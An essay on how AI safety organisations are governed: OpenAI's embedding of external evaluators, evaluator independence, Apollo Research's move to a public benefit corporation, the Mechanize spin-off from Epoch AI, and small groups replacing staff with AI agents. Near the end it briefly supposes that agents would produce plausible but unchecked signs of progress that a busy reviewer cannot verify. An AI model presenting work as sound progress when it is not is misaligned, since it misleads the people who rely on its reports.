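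OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR and two other evaluators on 16 November. Apollo's team of six will spend four months there and publish two reports. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of what Altman promised in September. OpenAI can't remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to publish anything an employee tells it that it can't establish independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo can report the refusal.

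Employees may also hesitate to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Evaluators learn less from access to the building when employees are afraid to talk to them.

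In AI safety evaluation, having more organisations could make matters worse. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship in which evaluators have no uniform rules to rely on. If there are 20 small evaluators and one insists on the right to publish, a company can choose one of the other 19. Competition helps donors, who want the most rigorous evaluator, but the company being tested may want the most accommodating one.

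Common terms for evaluators would help more than extra evaluators. A group of evaluators has made a start with an open letter arguing that evaluators who work inside AI companies should have no other significant business with them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with Anthropic's choice of the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic will pay directly and with which it already runs a joint business group.

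### When a small safety group takes investors

In January 2026, Apollo Research left its non-profit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, because it expected demand for its work to outgrow what a non-profit could serve (Apollo Research, 2026). It raised money from investors and set up a separate team to sell tools for monitoring AI agents, but promised to expand its research as well.

This was arguably a reasoned change. Apollo says it had discussed the possibility publicly since 2023, and it paid the non-profit an independently assessed price for the intellectual property it took over. It also gave one of its three board seats to a "mission director", Daniel Kokotajlo, who is independent of the company and its investors and may put the mission before other considerations. When the board grows to six, it will have two such seats. But mission directors can be outvoted, two to one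 now and four to two on the larger board, so their power will depend on rules that Apollo was still developing.

Investors give Apollo a reason to want its products to sell, and its likely first customers are companies that build or use the most advanced agents. If Apollo sold its monitoring tools to a company it was also evaluating, it could lose a customer by publishing a critical report. Its policy against outside grants and investments would not clearly rule out such a sale. In 2023, Hobbhahn advised founders to check that their plans fitted their investors' vision, because otherwise they would certainly end up in conflict.

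Size does not explain why organisations become public benefit corporations. Luthien, another safety group, is also becoming one, though McAleese counted only one person there in 2025, compared with 19 at Apollo. Luthien's charter lets an outside guardian of the mission choose a director, but Luthien has postponed the appointment with no deadline. For now, its mission depends on its founders, whose shares carry seven times the normal votes.

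### Epoch AI and Mechanize

A small organisation can keep its own mission and still produce people who pursue a very different one. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies how quickly AI is improving and what limits it, got much of its funding from philanthropists worried about AI risk. In April 2025 three of its researchers, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced a company called Mechanize. They planned to build simulated workplaces where AI systems could learn to do people's jobs, and their eventual goal was to automate the whole economy. They estimated the possible market as the total of the world's wages, about $60 trillion a year.

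FHI's governance team left Oxford to continue the same work, but the founders of Mechanize used what they had learned at Epoch about the limits on AI to start removing those limits. They did not see this as a betrayal, since they expected automation to make people much richer. Donors had supported Epoch so that society could prepare for advanced AI, but they had also helped train people who now wanted to bring it about sooner.

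Growth is a poor explanation for this departure, because Epoch had at most a few dozen staff and a researcher can leave a group of five as easily as one of 500. The founders' beliefs and the size of the market explain it better. The departure also doesn't show that Epoch drifted from its mission. An organisation may keep to its purpose more easily after people who want something else have left, although its donors still lose part of what they paid for.

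The Mechanize case weakens one of Hobbhahn's replies to his critics. He accepted that a new safety group might switch to making AI more powerful, but thought the risk was manageable, partly because an organisation with less than about $50 million probably couldn't train a model close to the most advanced ones. Mechanize could speed up progress without training such a model, because a small team with the right knowledge was enough to supply the companies that did.

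### AI agents in place of staff

A group might also avoid the choice between growing and staying small by giving more of its work to AI agents. MIRI hired engineers to test a few people's ideas, and some of the engineers left when the project failed. A group with a similar plan today could ask agents to write much of the code. If the idea failed, the group could stop the agents without putting anyone out of work, so its leaders would have one less reason to continue a bad project.

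How far this works depends on whether agents can do the research as well as the programming. If they can only write code, they can replace some engineers, but the group will still need people who can choose worthwhile problems and judge the results.

That judgement can become the new limit on a small group's output. Suppose its head has 30 hours a week to review results. Experienced researchers check their own work carefully, so the head needs three hours for each of their results and can review ten a week. Agents produce results almost without limit, but each result takes six hours to review because the head can't assume any part of it is right. The group can rely on only five results a week, whether it runs ten agents or a thousand. To get more, it must hire another good reviewer or accept work that nobody has properly checked.

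A group of five could develop the fault that Arnold feared in large companies if its head accepts unchecked work. Its agents would produce plausible signs of progress, and the head, the only person able to tell whether the progress was real, would be too busy to look.

Agents also replace dependence on staff with dependence on AI companies. A researcher who disagrees with an AI company can still work for its critics, but the company can raise the price of its agents or withdraw them. A safety group that relies on them for most of its engineering would need the company's cooperation every day, even if it never took a donation. It could reduce the risk by using models from several companies, or models it can run on its own computers, though these may be less capable.
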